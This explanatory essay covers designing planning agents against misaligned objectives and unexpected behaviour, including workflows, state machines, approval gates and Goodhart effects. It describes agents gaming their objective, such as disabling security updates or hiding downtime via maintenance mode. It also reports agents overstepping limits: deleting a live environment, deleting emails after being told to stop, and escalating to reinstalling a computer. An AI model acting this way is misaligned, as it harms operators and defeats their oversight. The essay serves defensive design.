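# Designing autonomous planning agents against misaligned objectives and unexpected behaviour

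## What a planning agent is and how it can go wrong

A planning agent is a computer system that takes a goal from a person and works out for itself which steps will reach it. Most planning agents today run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The builder connects the model to tools such as a command line, a web browser, an email account or a company database. The agent tries a step, looks at what happened and changes its plan if necessary. Programmers use these agents to write and repair code, and companies use them to handle expense claims and customer support and to maintain their own computer systems.

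The difference between an agent and an ordinary program is one of degree. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues judge how agentic a system is by how hard its goal is, how complicated its surroundings are, how well it copes with surprises and how long it can work without supervision. The part of their definition that matters to a designer is that these systems pursue goals "without their behavior having been specified in advance". People buy agents for this property, but it also makes the designer answerable for actions she has never seen.

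### The agent loop

A planning agent runs on a fairly simple loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, combines the user's request, the standing instructions and a description of every available tool into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model then writes either a final answer or a tool request, such as a command to run. The harness carries out any tool request, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes a message that contains no tool request.

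That cycle of observing, deciding, acting and feeding the result into the next decision is called the agent loop. The agent's memory is mostly its prompt, which grows with every step. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Late in a long run, the agent is therefore working from a condensed account of what it did earlier.

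The plan is also text. Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a task plan. The model can revise the plan whenever a result comes back, so replanning needs no separate mechanism.

The run ends when the model stops calling tools, and nothing in the basic cycle checks whether the job is done.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives an example of the loop. A user asks Claude, the company's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and the vendor, categorise the expense and submit it. Then the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't have the cap amount, so it asks the user whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. Once the user agrees, Claude reads the policy and continues with a better plan, even though nobody wrote a branch for that situation.

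In ordinary software, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance, along with every exception. For example, a script that updates a server every Sunday night might stop sending customers to the machine, install the updates, restart it, run a check, and then either let the customers back in or, if the check fails, page an engineer. Anyone who can read the script knows what it can do. The order of the steps and the rules for moving from one to the next are called the program's control flow.

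Language models can also run inside a fixed control flow. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls such systems workflows and keeps the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. According to Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), the developer of a workflow writes the sequence of steps, while the developer of an agent writes the conditions under which the model may choose its own sequence. Many working products combine the two.

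### An agent that looks after servers

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of its servers and tells it to minimise downtime, the time when customers cannot use them. This scenario is invented, but "Minimise downtime for this server" is the sample goal in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six national cyber security agencies wrote together.

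The agent has a monitoring dashboard, a command line on each server, a tool that installs and configures software updates, control of the load balancer (the device that decides which server each customer reaches), a file for its own notes, and a channel to the engineer on call. A good run might go like this:

1. The agent reads the dashboard and finds one web server answering slowly.
2. It opens that server's logs and sees that the disk is almost full.
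3. It writes a plan: send customers to another server, clear space, restart the web service, test it, bring the customers back.
4. It redirects the customers and deletes temporary files, but this frees far less space than it expected.
5. It looks again, finds an old application writing an enormous debugging file, and changes the plan: compress the file and switch the debugging off.
6. It restarts the service, tests it, brings the customers back, leaves a message for the engineer and stops.

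Step five is why the company pays for an agent instead of relying on a fixed script. A script for full disks, built like the Sunday-night one, would have deleted the temporary files, found the disk still nearly full and woken someone up.

### Three faults

Suppose the same agent notices that most of the recorded downtime comes from restarts, and that most restarts follow security updates. It turns the updates off. Downtime falls to the lowest level the company has recorded, but the servers become easier to break into every week. The agencies use this example themselves. The agent has met its stated objective, which is the goal as written in the instructions or the score. It has not met the intended objective, which is what the people responsible want, including everything they did not think to write down. An agent that pursues something other than the intended objective has a misaligned objective.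 Misalignment can come from faulty wording, as here, or from faulty learning during the model's training. Satisfying the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose is called specification gaming.

An agent with the right objective can still fail by never finishing. Suppose it restarts a service and the health check fails. It reads the logs, forms a theory, changes a setting and restarts the service, but the check fails again. The service is fine, but the health check points to an address that no longer exists. The agent treats each failure as a reason to try again, and a harness with no limit on the number of rounds will allow attempts for as long as the model keeps making them. This is a recursive decision loop, in which the agent's decisions trigger further decisions of the same kind, by repeating a step, replanning, or handing the job to another agent that does the same.

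The third fault can arise from something the agent does well. Before a big update, it moves customers off the server, as a careful engineer would. But the company also runs an old cost-saving program that switches off any machine with no traffic for ten minutes. The program switches the server off halfway through the update, and the server will not start again. Both actions were sensible on their own, but nobody had considered how they would interact.

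This is unexpected behaviour, which people often call emergent. Here, "emergent" means that nobody specified or foresaw the behaviour, and that it arose from the combination of model, objective, tools, surroundings and other agents. The term "emergent misalignment" refers to a separate finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely.

A real incident resembles the third case. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes reporting by the Financial Times, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. According to that reporting, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let its coding agent Kiro make some changes in mid-December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours. Amazon blames a misconfigured role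 that gave the engineer's account wider access than it should have had, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It adds that only one service in one region was affected.

Both accounts can be true. The agent chose a plan that involved the deletion, and loose permissions allowed it to carry that plan out. Amazon is right that one outage cannot show that agents are more accident-prone than people. But The Decoder reports that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, and that Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

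These failures should be treated separately because they need different fixes. A limit of fifty steps would stop the endless restarts, but it wouldn't stop the agent from disabling updates, which takes perhaps two steps. A perfectly worded objective would keep the updates on, but the agent would still keep trying to satisfy a broken health check. Neither fix would have revealed the cost-saving program.

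Each fault can cause the others, though. An instruction to minimise downtime has no end point, since there is always another minute to remove, so a badly stated objective can keep a loop running. A loop can also have unexpected effects. Forty restarts in an hour, for example, may overload a database that every other server depends on. Unexpected behaviour can in turn lead to a misaligned objective. Suppose the agent puts a server into maintenance mode for a good reason and learns that the dashboard stops counting downtime while the mode is on. It now has a way to score well without keeping anything running. An engineer who reads the logs the next morning sees only the last fault in the sequence and may well fix the wrong thing.

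### What the designer settles before release

Design time is the period before release, when people settle five parts of the agent's design. The instructions state the objective and any prohibitions. The choice of tools determines what the agent can access or change. The control flow determines which steps may follow which, except where the designer leaves that to the model. Limits cap the number of rounds, the money spent, the time or the permissions. Training shapes how the model tends to behave in situations the instructions don't cover.

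The rest is determined only as the agent runs: which steps it takes, how many and in what order, what it enters into each tool, when it changes its plan and, unless somebody has arranged otherwise, when it stops. In the server example, the company can decide at design time whether the update tool has an "off" setting that the agent can reach, but not whether the agent will ever try to use it.

Several parties usually share these decisions. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the model developer, who trains the model, from the system deployer, who writes the standing instructions and connects the tools, and the user, who sets the particular goal. In their example, a user asks an agent for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and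 the user could have declined to let the agent make purchases. So part of the stated objective may arrive after design time, from someone the designer never meets. The server company is in an easier position because its own engineers both deploy the agent and write its goal.

Liu divides the same subject more finely, into eight layers that range from the choice of model to the ways a person can interrupt a run. Among them are layers for the information that reaches the model, the tools it can use, the conditions under which a proposed action is carried out, and how the loop is bounded and stopped. As decent evidence that such choices matter, Liu cites an early result in which GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards, went from 48.1% to 95.1% on a set of coding problems once researchers ran it in an iterative loop. This result is about capability. It shows that the design around a model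 can make an agent much better at reaching a goal, which is useful only if the goal is the right one.

### The agencies' guidance of May 2026

The fullest official statement on the subject so far came out on 1 May 2026, when CISA (2026), the United States' civilian cyber security agency, announced the joint guidance. Its co-authors are the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They sort the risks into five kinds:

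- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs, so that whoever tricks or takes over the agent inherits that access.
- Design and configuration risks come from careless set-up, such as checking permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act unexpectedly, do harm or become exploitable.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world, and the agencies' scenario here has agents that keep replanning and passing tasks along until the system strains.
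- Accountability risks arise because a long chain of automated decisions makes it hard to establish what caused an outcome.

Misaligned objectives and unexpected behaviour both fall under behaviour risks, while the recursive loop turns up under structure.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe several ways an agent can pursue the wrong goal. It may find a shortcut that technically meets the goal but defeats its purpose, push a reasonable goal to an extreme when no one has enforced a limit, or misread a vaguely described task. They also warn that agents may behave unpredictably. Agents may chain tools together in sequences no one anticipated, and small errors may grow into large ones along the way. This makes it difficult to assess the risk fully before deployment.

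Two of their many recommendations concern planning directly. Developers should "define explicit control flows to bound autonomous planning", so that the agent cannot go beyond authorised objectives or actions. Deployers should give the agent clear, constrained objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules. For the server agent, an explicit control flow might mean code that blocks a restart until customers have moved elsewhere and gives the agent no access to the setting that disables updates. Under the second recommendation, "minimise downtime" might become "keep downtime low; do not disable or postpone security updates; do not change how downtime is measured".

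Spelling out the whole control flow and listing prohibitions both have obvious weaknesses. A complete control flow turns the agent back into the Sunday-night script, and the company loses the agent that found the debugging file. A list of prohibitions covers only what its author thought of, and nobody would have anticipated the cost-saving program. An agent may also ignore prohibitions that exist only as text for the model to read. The agencies warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives, which is presumably why they also recommend deny lists and constraints that the agent cannot override.

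The guidance reports no trial of either measure. Its scenarios are hypothetical, and it says present evaluation methods are so patchy that reliable validation of an agent's security is "nearly impossible". The two recommendations therefore rest on the judgement of six agencies and very little data, and we need evidence from elsewhere to determine whether they work. In the meantime, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out putting an agent in charge of a company's servers.

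## Choosing how much of the plan the agent makes itself

There are several options between the Sunday-night script and an agent that decides everything as it goes. The model can work within steps that a developer has fixed, choose among a few permitted steps, write a complete plan for someone to check, or decide what to do next after each result. Each extra degree of freedom lets the agent handle more situations that nobody planned for, but also makes its behaviour harder to predict.

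### Four designs

A fixed workflow gives the model the least freedom. The code calls the model only inside a step, perhaps to read a log and name the likely fault. The model cannot skip a step, add one or go back unless the code has a branch for it. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as having "no authority over the global workflow topology". In a fixed workflow for full disks, the model might correctly identify the runaway debugging file, but the workflow would do nothing about it if nobody had written a step for that. The design suits jobs that go through the same stages every time. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) reports that practitioners argue for it in such jobs because it brings steadier results, easier debugging and tighter control of costs.

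A state machine leaves more to the model. The developer defines a set of states, such as "diagnosing" or "testing", and the permitted moves between them. The model picks its next move from those that the current state allows, and each state can have its own tools. RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs, works roughly like this. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes it as using a state machine to restrict which tools the model can use at each stage. The developer has to think of every useful move beforehand, because the agent cannot make a move she forgot. State machines suit jobs such as looking after servers, where the order of steps matters for safety but their content varies.

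Under plan-then-execute, the model writes the whole plan before it acts, a person or a program checks it, and ordinary code carries it out. The agent cannot improvise, so a malicious web page that it reads partway through cannot add steps to the plan, although the page can still corrupt information that later steps use. However, the plan rests on what the agent knew at the start. In the earlier disk example, the agent found out that the temporary files were too small only after deleting them. A plan-then-execute agent would have had to stop at that point and submit a new plan. The design works well when the agent can find out most of what it needs before it changes anything.

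The ReAct pattern (from "reason" and "act") gives the agent the most freedom. It is the basic agent loop, except that the model writes down a thought before each tool call. The model may change the entire plan after any step, and only its tools and permissions limit what it can do. This suits debugging, research and other work where each result determines what to try next.

That same freedom lets an agent drift away from its task. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* describes an agent asked to find an old email. Its search fails, so it changes its script. The new script fails because some software is missing, so the agent installs it. The installation conflicts with something else, which the agent also changes, until it concludes that the computer needs a complete reinstallation. Each step is a reasonable response to the one before, but nobody who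 asked for an email would have agreed to reinstall the computer.

Designers often fix some parts of the plan and leave others to the agent. The UK government's *Agentic AI* distinguishes two ways of coordinating these parts. In orchestration, a central controller sets the order of operations. For example, an online shop follows a well-known sequence that starts with checking the customer's account, then prices and stock. The model doesn't need to work out this sequence, although it may choose which function performs each step. In choreography, parts of the system react to events independently. When an item runs out, for example, one part raises a back-order and another emails the customer once the item arrives.

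The server company already has some choreography, because its cost-saving program reacts to an event (ten minutes without traffic) and no central controller has a record of it. Event-driven systems are easy to extend because nobody has to write down how all the parts fit together, but they can surprise the people who run them for the same reason.

### The server agent drawn two ways

The same maintenance agent looks quite different as a state machine and as a free loop:

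```
STATE MACHINE

Watch -> Diagnose -> Move customers -> Repair -> Test -> Bring back -> Watch

^        |

+-fails--+

From any state: Call the engineer

FREE LOOP

Read the history -> Choose any tool -> Run it -> Add the result
     ^                                                 |
     +-------------------------------------------------+

Ends when the model asks for no tool
```

In the state machine, the restart command is available only in the Repair state, and the agent can enter Repair only after moving customers. No state contains a tool that disables security updates. The model still does the difficult work of finding the debugging file in Diagnose and deciding what to do about it in Repair. In the free loop, the agent may do the same things in the same order, but nothing requires it to.

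The state machine can prevent useful repairs. If the fault is in the load balancer, the agent cannot move customers anywhere, so it can never enter Repair and can only call the engineer. An agent free to choose its own steps might have fixed the load balancer.

The drawing also shows which faults a state machine does not prevent. The agent can loop between Repair and Test forever if the health check is broken, so the design still needs a limit on attempts, which a later section covers. The cost-saving program will still switch off the empty server, because the program is not in the diagram.

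### How small errors add up

If a run succeeds only when every step goes right, the chance of success falls as the agent takes more steps on its own. For *n* steps that each go right with probability *p*, that chance is *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 20-step run succeeds about 82% of the time and a 100-step run about 37%. To complete 100 steps nine times out of ten, an agent needs to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

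This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real errors tend to cluster. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the agent misunderstands the task in 1% of its runs and gets every step of those runs wrong, while its other runs are perfect. Its steps are still 99% reliable on average, but 99% of its 100-step runs succeed. Steps may also become less reliable as a run goes on, for instance because the agent is working from a summary of its earlier work, and then the formula is too optimistic.

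The formula also treats every error as fatal, but an agent that checks the results of its actions can often correct its errors. If it corrects a share *c* of them, the chance that a step leaves an uncorrected error falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). An agent that corrects half its errors completes 100 steps about 61% of the time, and one that corrects nine in ten does so about 90% of the time. This is the best argument for letting an agent replan, because an agent following a rigid plan can recover only from the errors the plan's author expected.

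But correction works only if the agent can notice the error and undo it. If the agent deletes a database that has no backup, it can't recover the data by reasoning better afterwards. Corrections can also create new problems, as each of the email agent's corrections did.

Keeping runs short limits how much errors compound, and many companies did this in 2025. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step run succeeds about 90% of the time. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners with 86 deployed or pilot systems, conducted between April and November of that year. In the study, 68% of the systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Many respondents came through the researchers' own networks, which may have skewed the figure, and it has probably changed since because agents can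 now work for much longer. Pan and colleagues report that the teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep control, and this reason may have changed less than the percentage.

### Fixed workflows and free agents compared

Software repair supplied some early evidence on whether fixing the steps in advance makes an agent perform better. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the job needed an agent at all, using a system in which the model never decides what happens next. The system always locates the likely fault, writes 40 candidate patches and runs tests to choose one. Using GPT-4o, it fixed 96 of the 300 problems (32%) in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports, at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. SWE-agent, which lets the model choose the steps, fixed between 18% and 23% at $1.62 to $2.53 per problem, depending on the model used.

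Eight closed-source systems scored higher than Agentless, with the best at 43%, though one of the eight was built on Agentless. The fixed approach continued to do well the following year, when *PatchPilot* (Li et al.) reported that its rule-based workflow beat existing open-source methods for less than a dollar per problem. Models have improved so much since then that these results are mainly of historical interest.

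A broader comparison, *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, June 2026), tested fixed workflows against a ReAct agent on 19 benchmarks in areas such as finance, medicine and travel planning. The workflows took about six weeks to build, and the agent had the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The workflows averaged 0.64 for correctness against the agent's 0.56, and cost $0.70 per hundred tasks against $1.66. The gap in correctness was much wider on tax calculations, at 0.50 against 0.15. The agent did better on seven of the 19 benchmarks, usually by a little, including a customer-service test in which it had to deal with a simulated shopper.

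The comparison was somewhat unfair to the agent. The researchers tuned each workflow by hand on practice problems but gave the agent only a default prompt, so the workflows contained knowledge about how to do each task that the agent never received. Kumar and colleagues also tried hand-written prompts with no tools and no loop. These averaged 0.56 as well, up from 0.47 for the default prompt, and much of that improvement came from prompts that suggested a procedure.

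*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) provides similar evidence. Agents attempted 12 tasks twice, once with brief, vague instructions and once with exact file paths and formats. They passed more checkpoints with the exact instructions, at about the same cost, although several tasks showed no improvement. Fixed workflows therefore probably get much of their advantage from someone having already worked out how to do the job, and a designer can give much of that knowledge to an agent that plans for itself by writing it into the instructions.

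Agents that choose their own steps also spend some of them exploring their environment. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), a coding model had to write a missing piece of a program. It scored 66.57 when it wrote the code directly, 39.62 as an agent with ten steps, and 63.51 as an agent with 75 steps. A smaller model from the same family did better as an agent than when writing the code directly, so working as an agent does not always lower the score.

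More structure can be wasteful too. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (October 2026) compares a single agent loop with a fixed workflow that divides the work among several agents. Both used Claude Opus 5 and settled the same files in about the same time per file, but the loop cost about 40% as much as the workflow. This is one pair of runs on one kind of job, and the number of agents changed along with the control flow. Still, it is the only comparison here that uses a leading 2026 model, and it favours the loop.

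Designers can change how much the agent plans over time. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes an incident-handling platform that starts with agents that plan their own steps, then converts the sequences that keep working into fixed code that runs without a model. Agents still handle new kinds of incident, and they take over again when a fixed routine stops working. Over eight months, costs fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents doubled. The figures come from one organisation with no control group, so some of the savings may have other causes. For the server company, this would mean letting the agent find the debugging file the first few times, then writing a script to find it.

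But a fixed workflow is easier to understand only if somebody has read it. When models wrote the workflows in a study by Kumar and colleagues, the results were usually more accurate than the hand-built ones. On three tasks, though, the models wrote programs that ignored the tools the designers had provided, and these programs were sometimes hundreds of steps long. Kumar and colleagues leave auditing such workflows to later research.

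Fixed workflows may well lose their performance advantage as models get stronger, but the safety argument for them depends less on how good the model is. A self-planning agent can learn from written instructions to move customers before a restart, but only code can guarantee that it does.

### Checking a plan before it runs

An agent that writes its whole plan first gives the designer something to check, and classical planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, supplies a method. Engineers describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and its effects, which become true once it finishes. For an update to server A, the description might look like this:

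| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Move customers off A | Server B is healthy | A has no customers |
| Install the update | A has no customers | A needs a restart |
| Restart A | A has no customers | A is running but untested |
| Test A | A is running | A has passed its test |
| Bring customers back | A has passed its test | A has customers |

Suppose the agent proposes to move the customers, install the update, restart the server and bring the customers back. Before the agent touches the server, the checker goes through the plan with a list of known facts. It checks each action's preconditions against the list, then adds the action's effects to it. It rejects the plan at the last step because the list doesn't show that A passed its test.

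Hierarchical task networks also restrict how a plan may be put together. Engineers write approved methods for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. "Repair a server" might break down into moving customers off it, fixing the fault, testing the server and moving customers back, while "fix the fault" might mean clearing disk space, undoing an update or restarting a service. A plan is valid only if these methods can produce it. A plan that switches off security updates might meet every precondition, but the checker would reject it because no approved method includes that step.

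Language models can supply plans for checkers like these to test. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati et al., 2024) argues that a language model cannot reliably verify its own plans but is a good source of candidates. In its design, the model proposes a plan, external critics test it, and their feedback goes back into the prompt until a plan passes.

A ReAct agent has no complete plan to inspect, so the checks have to apply to single actions. AgentSpec, a rule language by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), applies such checks while the agent runs. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to test and a response, such as blocking the action or asking the user. For the server agent, a rule triggered by a restart request could test whether any customers are on the server and block the restart if there are.

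All these methods check a plan against a description that people wrote. If the description leaves out the cost-saving program, a plan that empties the server for twenty minutes will pass. Describing a whole company's computer systems is also a lot of work, and the description goes out of date whenever somebody changes them.

Results from network engineering suggest that an external verifier can improve an agent's repairs, but only if the model can come up with good ones. In *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026), the small model GPT-5 mini repaired faulty network settings using feedback from a verifier. After 20 steps it reached a fix score of 42.7%, about 10% better than a single call to the model, and fewer than 1% of its changes broke something that had worked. Another ten steps brought no further gain.

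Checks can also be wrong. Xia and colleagues' system wrote its own tests to decide whether a patch had fixed a bug. For 213 of the 300 problems, it produced a test that detected the original bug. When the researchers applied the real developers' fix, only 94 of those tests showed that the bug was gone, so more than half would have rejected a correct repair. Adding the tests still raised the number of bugs fixed from 81 to 96, partly because the system ignored a test that every patch failed. At least one candidate patch was correct for 126 problems, so the system failed to select a correct patch for 30 problems where it had already written one.

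A flawed check can be useful for choosing among candidates when a wrong choice would do little harm, but it would be a poor reason to let an agent do something as harmful as wiping a disk.

### What the agent can reach, and how freely it acts

Control flow determines how freely an agent acts, but the damage it can do depends at least as much on its tools. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority separates the two in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (version 1.5, May 2026). Action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

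An agent can have a lot of autonomy but little ability to change things, or the reverse. IMDA describes a programming agent that may search and read any file to diagnose a problem but cannot change anything. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure. The framework lists autonomy as a factor in how likely an error is, and the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions as factors in how bad it would be. For the server agent, a state machine makes a foolish restart less likely, while removing access to the customer database prevents any plan from deleting the records.

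The framework sets out four levels of human involvement:

- The agent proposes and the human operates, reviewing and approving every action.
- The agent and the human collaborate. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, and the human can take over or pause the work at any time.
- The agent operates and the human approves only critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.
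- The agent operates and the human observes, perhaps auditing its actions afterwards.

IMDA advises organisations to bound risk through design, mostly through limits that work whatever the model writes. If an agent should not use a tool, the designer should block the tool rather than just tell the agent not to use it. If the agent must follow a procedure, the designer should build the sequence into the workflow. Model-based safeguards are still useful where rules are hard to write, such as in detecting harmful content. IMDA's advice is close to the joint guidance's call for explicit control flows, but IMDA also gives examples of companies that have tried this approach.

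Dayos replaced its system for handling internal IT requests with an agent. Dayos first scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The user confirms each proposal, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent investigates in a ReAct loop and proposes a fix in writing, but an engineer has to approve it before anything happens. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and updates to live systems.

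This seems a sensible way to divide up freedom, because the loop is unrestricted exactly when the agent is only gathering information. It would leave the server agent with a much smaller job than "minimise downtime" implies, since many of its repairs would need an engineer's approval and it could not change security settings. The account is Dayos's own, and it gives savings in licence fees but no error rates.

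### Asking a person first

Approval is most valuable before steps that nobody can undo, because replanning cannot repair errors there. IMDA recommends it for irreversible actions such as permanent deletions and payments, for other high-stakes decisions, and for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the job. The server agent, for example, could compress log files on its own but wait for an engineer's approval before reinstalling anything.

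The code around the model has to enforce the approval requirement. United Nations University warns that an instruction to "ask for approval before dangerous actions" can become less effective over a long run, as the agent focuses on the immediate problem. It cites a Meta AI security researcher who reported that an agent working on her inbox began deleting messages and ignored her instructions to stop. If the code blocks the delete tool until a person approves the request, approval is still required even when the model forgets to ask for it.

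Requiring a person to approve every action, the strictest of the four levels, may in practice provide less protection than a few well-chosen gates, because people stop paying attention. An engineer who has approved two hundred sensible requests will probably not read the next one very carefully. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well for a while. A high volume of requests makes it worse. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale.

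Its remedies are to ask less often and to make each request easier to judge. A request should be short and state the risk clearly, and for dangerous actions the approver may have to write down a reason. The approver also needs to know enough to spot a bad plan. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, does some of this. It reads files without asking, requests permission to edit them once per session, and explains complicated commands in plain language. A user can approve a type of command permanently, but CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command of that type looks suspicious.

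IMDA also suggests measuring how approvers respond to requests. If they almost never reject one, or answer within a second or two, they may be approving without reading. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret on its own, though, because it could also mean that the agent rarely proposes anything that should be rejected. A company could find out which is true by occasionally inserting a request that any attentive engineer should refuse, with the action itself disabled.

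When nobody answers a request for approval, IMDA recommends refusing the action by default. This is surely right for a step that cannot be undone, but it means customers have to wait if the server fails at night and the engineer sleeps through the alert.

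## Why planning towards a stated objective can go wrong

Fixed procedures and approvals restrict how an agent pursues its goal, but they don't change the goal. An agent can follow every procedure and still work towards the wrong result, because the stated objective leaves out some of what people want. The company that asked for less downtime also wanted secure servers and honest records. It left these out partly because a full list of what it wanted would be endless, and partly because people tend to notice such wishes only when something violates them.

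This gap matters mainly because the agent may consider plans that an engineer would not. Engineers already want secure servers, so their plans mostly preserve what the objective omits. When they replace a failing disk or add a spare machine, less recorded downtime means a better service. But a planning agent may also consider turning off updates, or leaving a server in maintenance mode so that the dashboard stops counting downtime. Recorded downtime is a poor guide to the value of these plans. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people aim at the measure itself.

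### Choosing the plan with the best score

Suppose the agent writes several plans, scores each by how many hours of downtime it predicts the plan would save compared with an average plan, and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the plan's true value to the company and *X* is the error, which includes both bad forecasts and anything the score leaves out, such as a security risk. Suppose also that *V* and *X* are independent and that each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one hour. The scores are then right on average.

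A plan can reach the top because it is good or because its error happens to be large. Since the two parts vary equally, each supplies half of the winner's score on average:

| Plans compared | Winner's expected score (hours) | True value | Error | Chance that the score is too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 99.9% |

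The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, the highest of a hundred averages 2.51, and the highest of a thousand averages 3.24. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, and multiplying these averages by √2 gives the expected scores in the table. With *n* plans, the chance that the winning plan's score is too high is *n*/(*n* + 1), or one half if the agent writes only one plan.

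Comparing more plans still helps in this example, because the chosen plan's true value doubles when the number of plans rises from ten to a thousand. But the overestimate of its value also doubles, which can make a bad plan look attractive. Suppose that carrying out a plan costs the company as much as three hours of downtime. The plan that looks best out of a thousand then appears to gain the company 1.58 hours, but on average it loses 0.71 hours.

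Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. *Optimizer's curse*, an encyclopedia entry on their work, repeats their simplest example, in which three options are each worth zero and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and believes the estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased.

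The size of the exaggeration depends on how much of the spread in scores is noise. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give it as (1 − *h*²)*σκ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, *h*² is the share of their variance due to real differences, and *κ* is the expected highest draw. With *h*² = 1/2 and *σ* = √2, the formula reproduces the errors in the table. A more accurate score reduces the exaggeration directly, while *κ* grows slowly with the number of candidates.

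Hu and Tang also measured the effect. They had Alibaba's Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. The final score overstated the model's accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In separate runs that tested every candidate on 600 further questions, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first were real improvements, depending on the setting. The rest did not help, but a small test could easily make one of them look good.

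More questions help in that case because much of the error is random and averages out. But the server company could measure downtime every second for a year and learn nothing about a security risk that the score leaves out.

### When a few scores are wildly wrong

Enormous errors almost never occur under a normal distribution. They are less rare under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of earthquake losses, where a single event can outweigh all the others. Computer systems can easily produce such errors. For example, leaving a server in maintenance mode removes all of that server's downtime from the record, so the error in a plan's score isn't limited to half an hour.

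Comparing more plans can make the agent's choice worse. Suppose we change the example so that one plan in a thousand triggers a fault in the dashboard that adds 100 hours to its score but nothing to its value. An agent that compares ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan. The chance is about 10% with a hundred plans and 63% with a thousand. Whenever the agent finds one, it picks it. The expected true value of its choice rises from about 1.1 hours with ten plans to 1.6 with a hundred, then falls to about 1.0 with a thousand.

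Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They keep only the options that score above a threshold *t*, then raise *t* without limit. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of what remains falls back to the average of all the options:

E[*V* | *V* + *X* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*]

Selecting options for very high scores achieves nothing when the error in the scores is heavy-tailed, because a very high score then probably comes from one huge error, which gives no information about the option's true value. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, an option with a very high score probably has both a fairly high value and a fairly large error, so the expected true value keeps growing without limit as selection gets stronger.

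Further optimisation of a stated objective can also lower the expected true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes this "strong Goodhart" regime, which appears as the tail of the objective's error gets heavier relative to that of the true goal.

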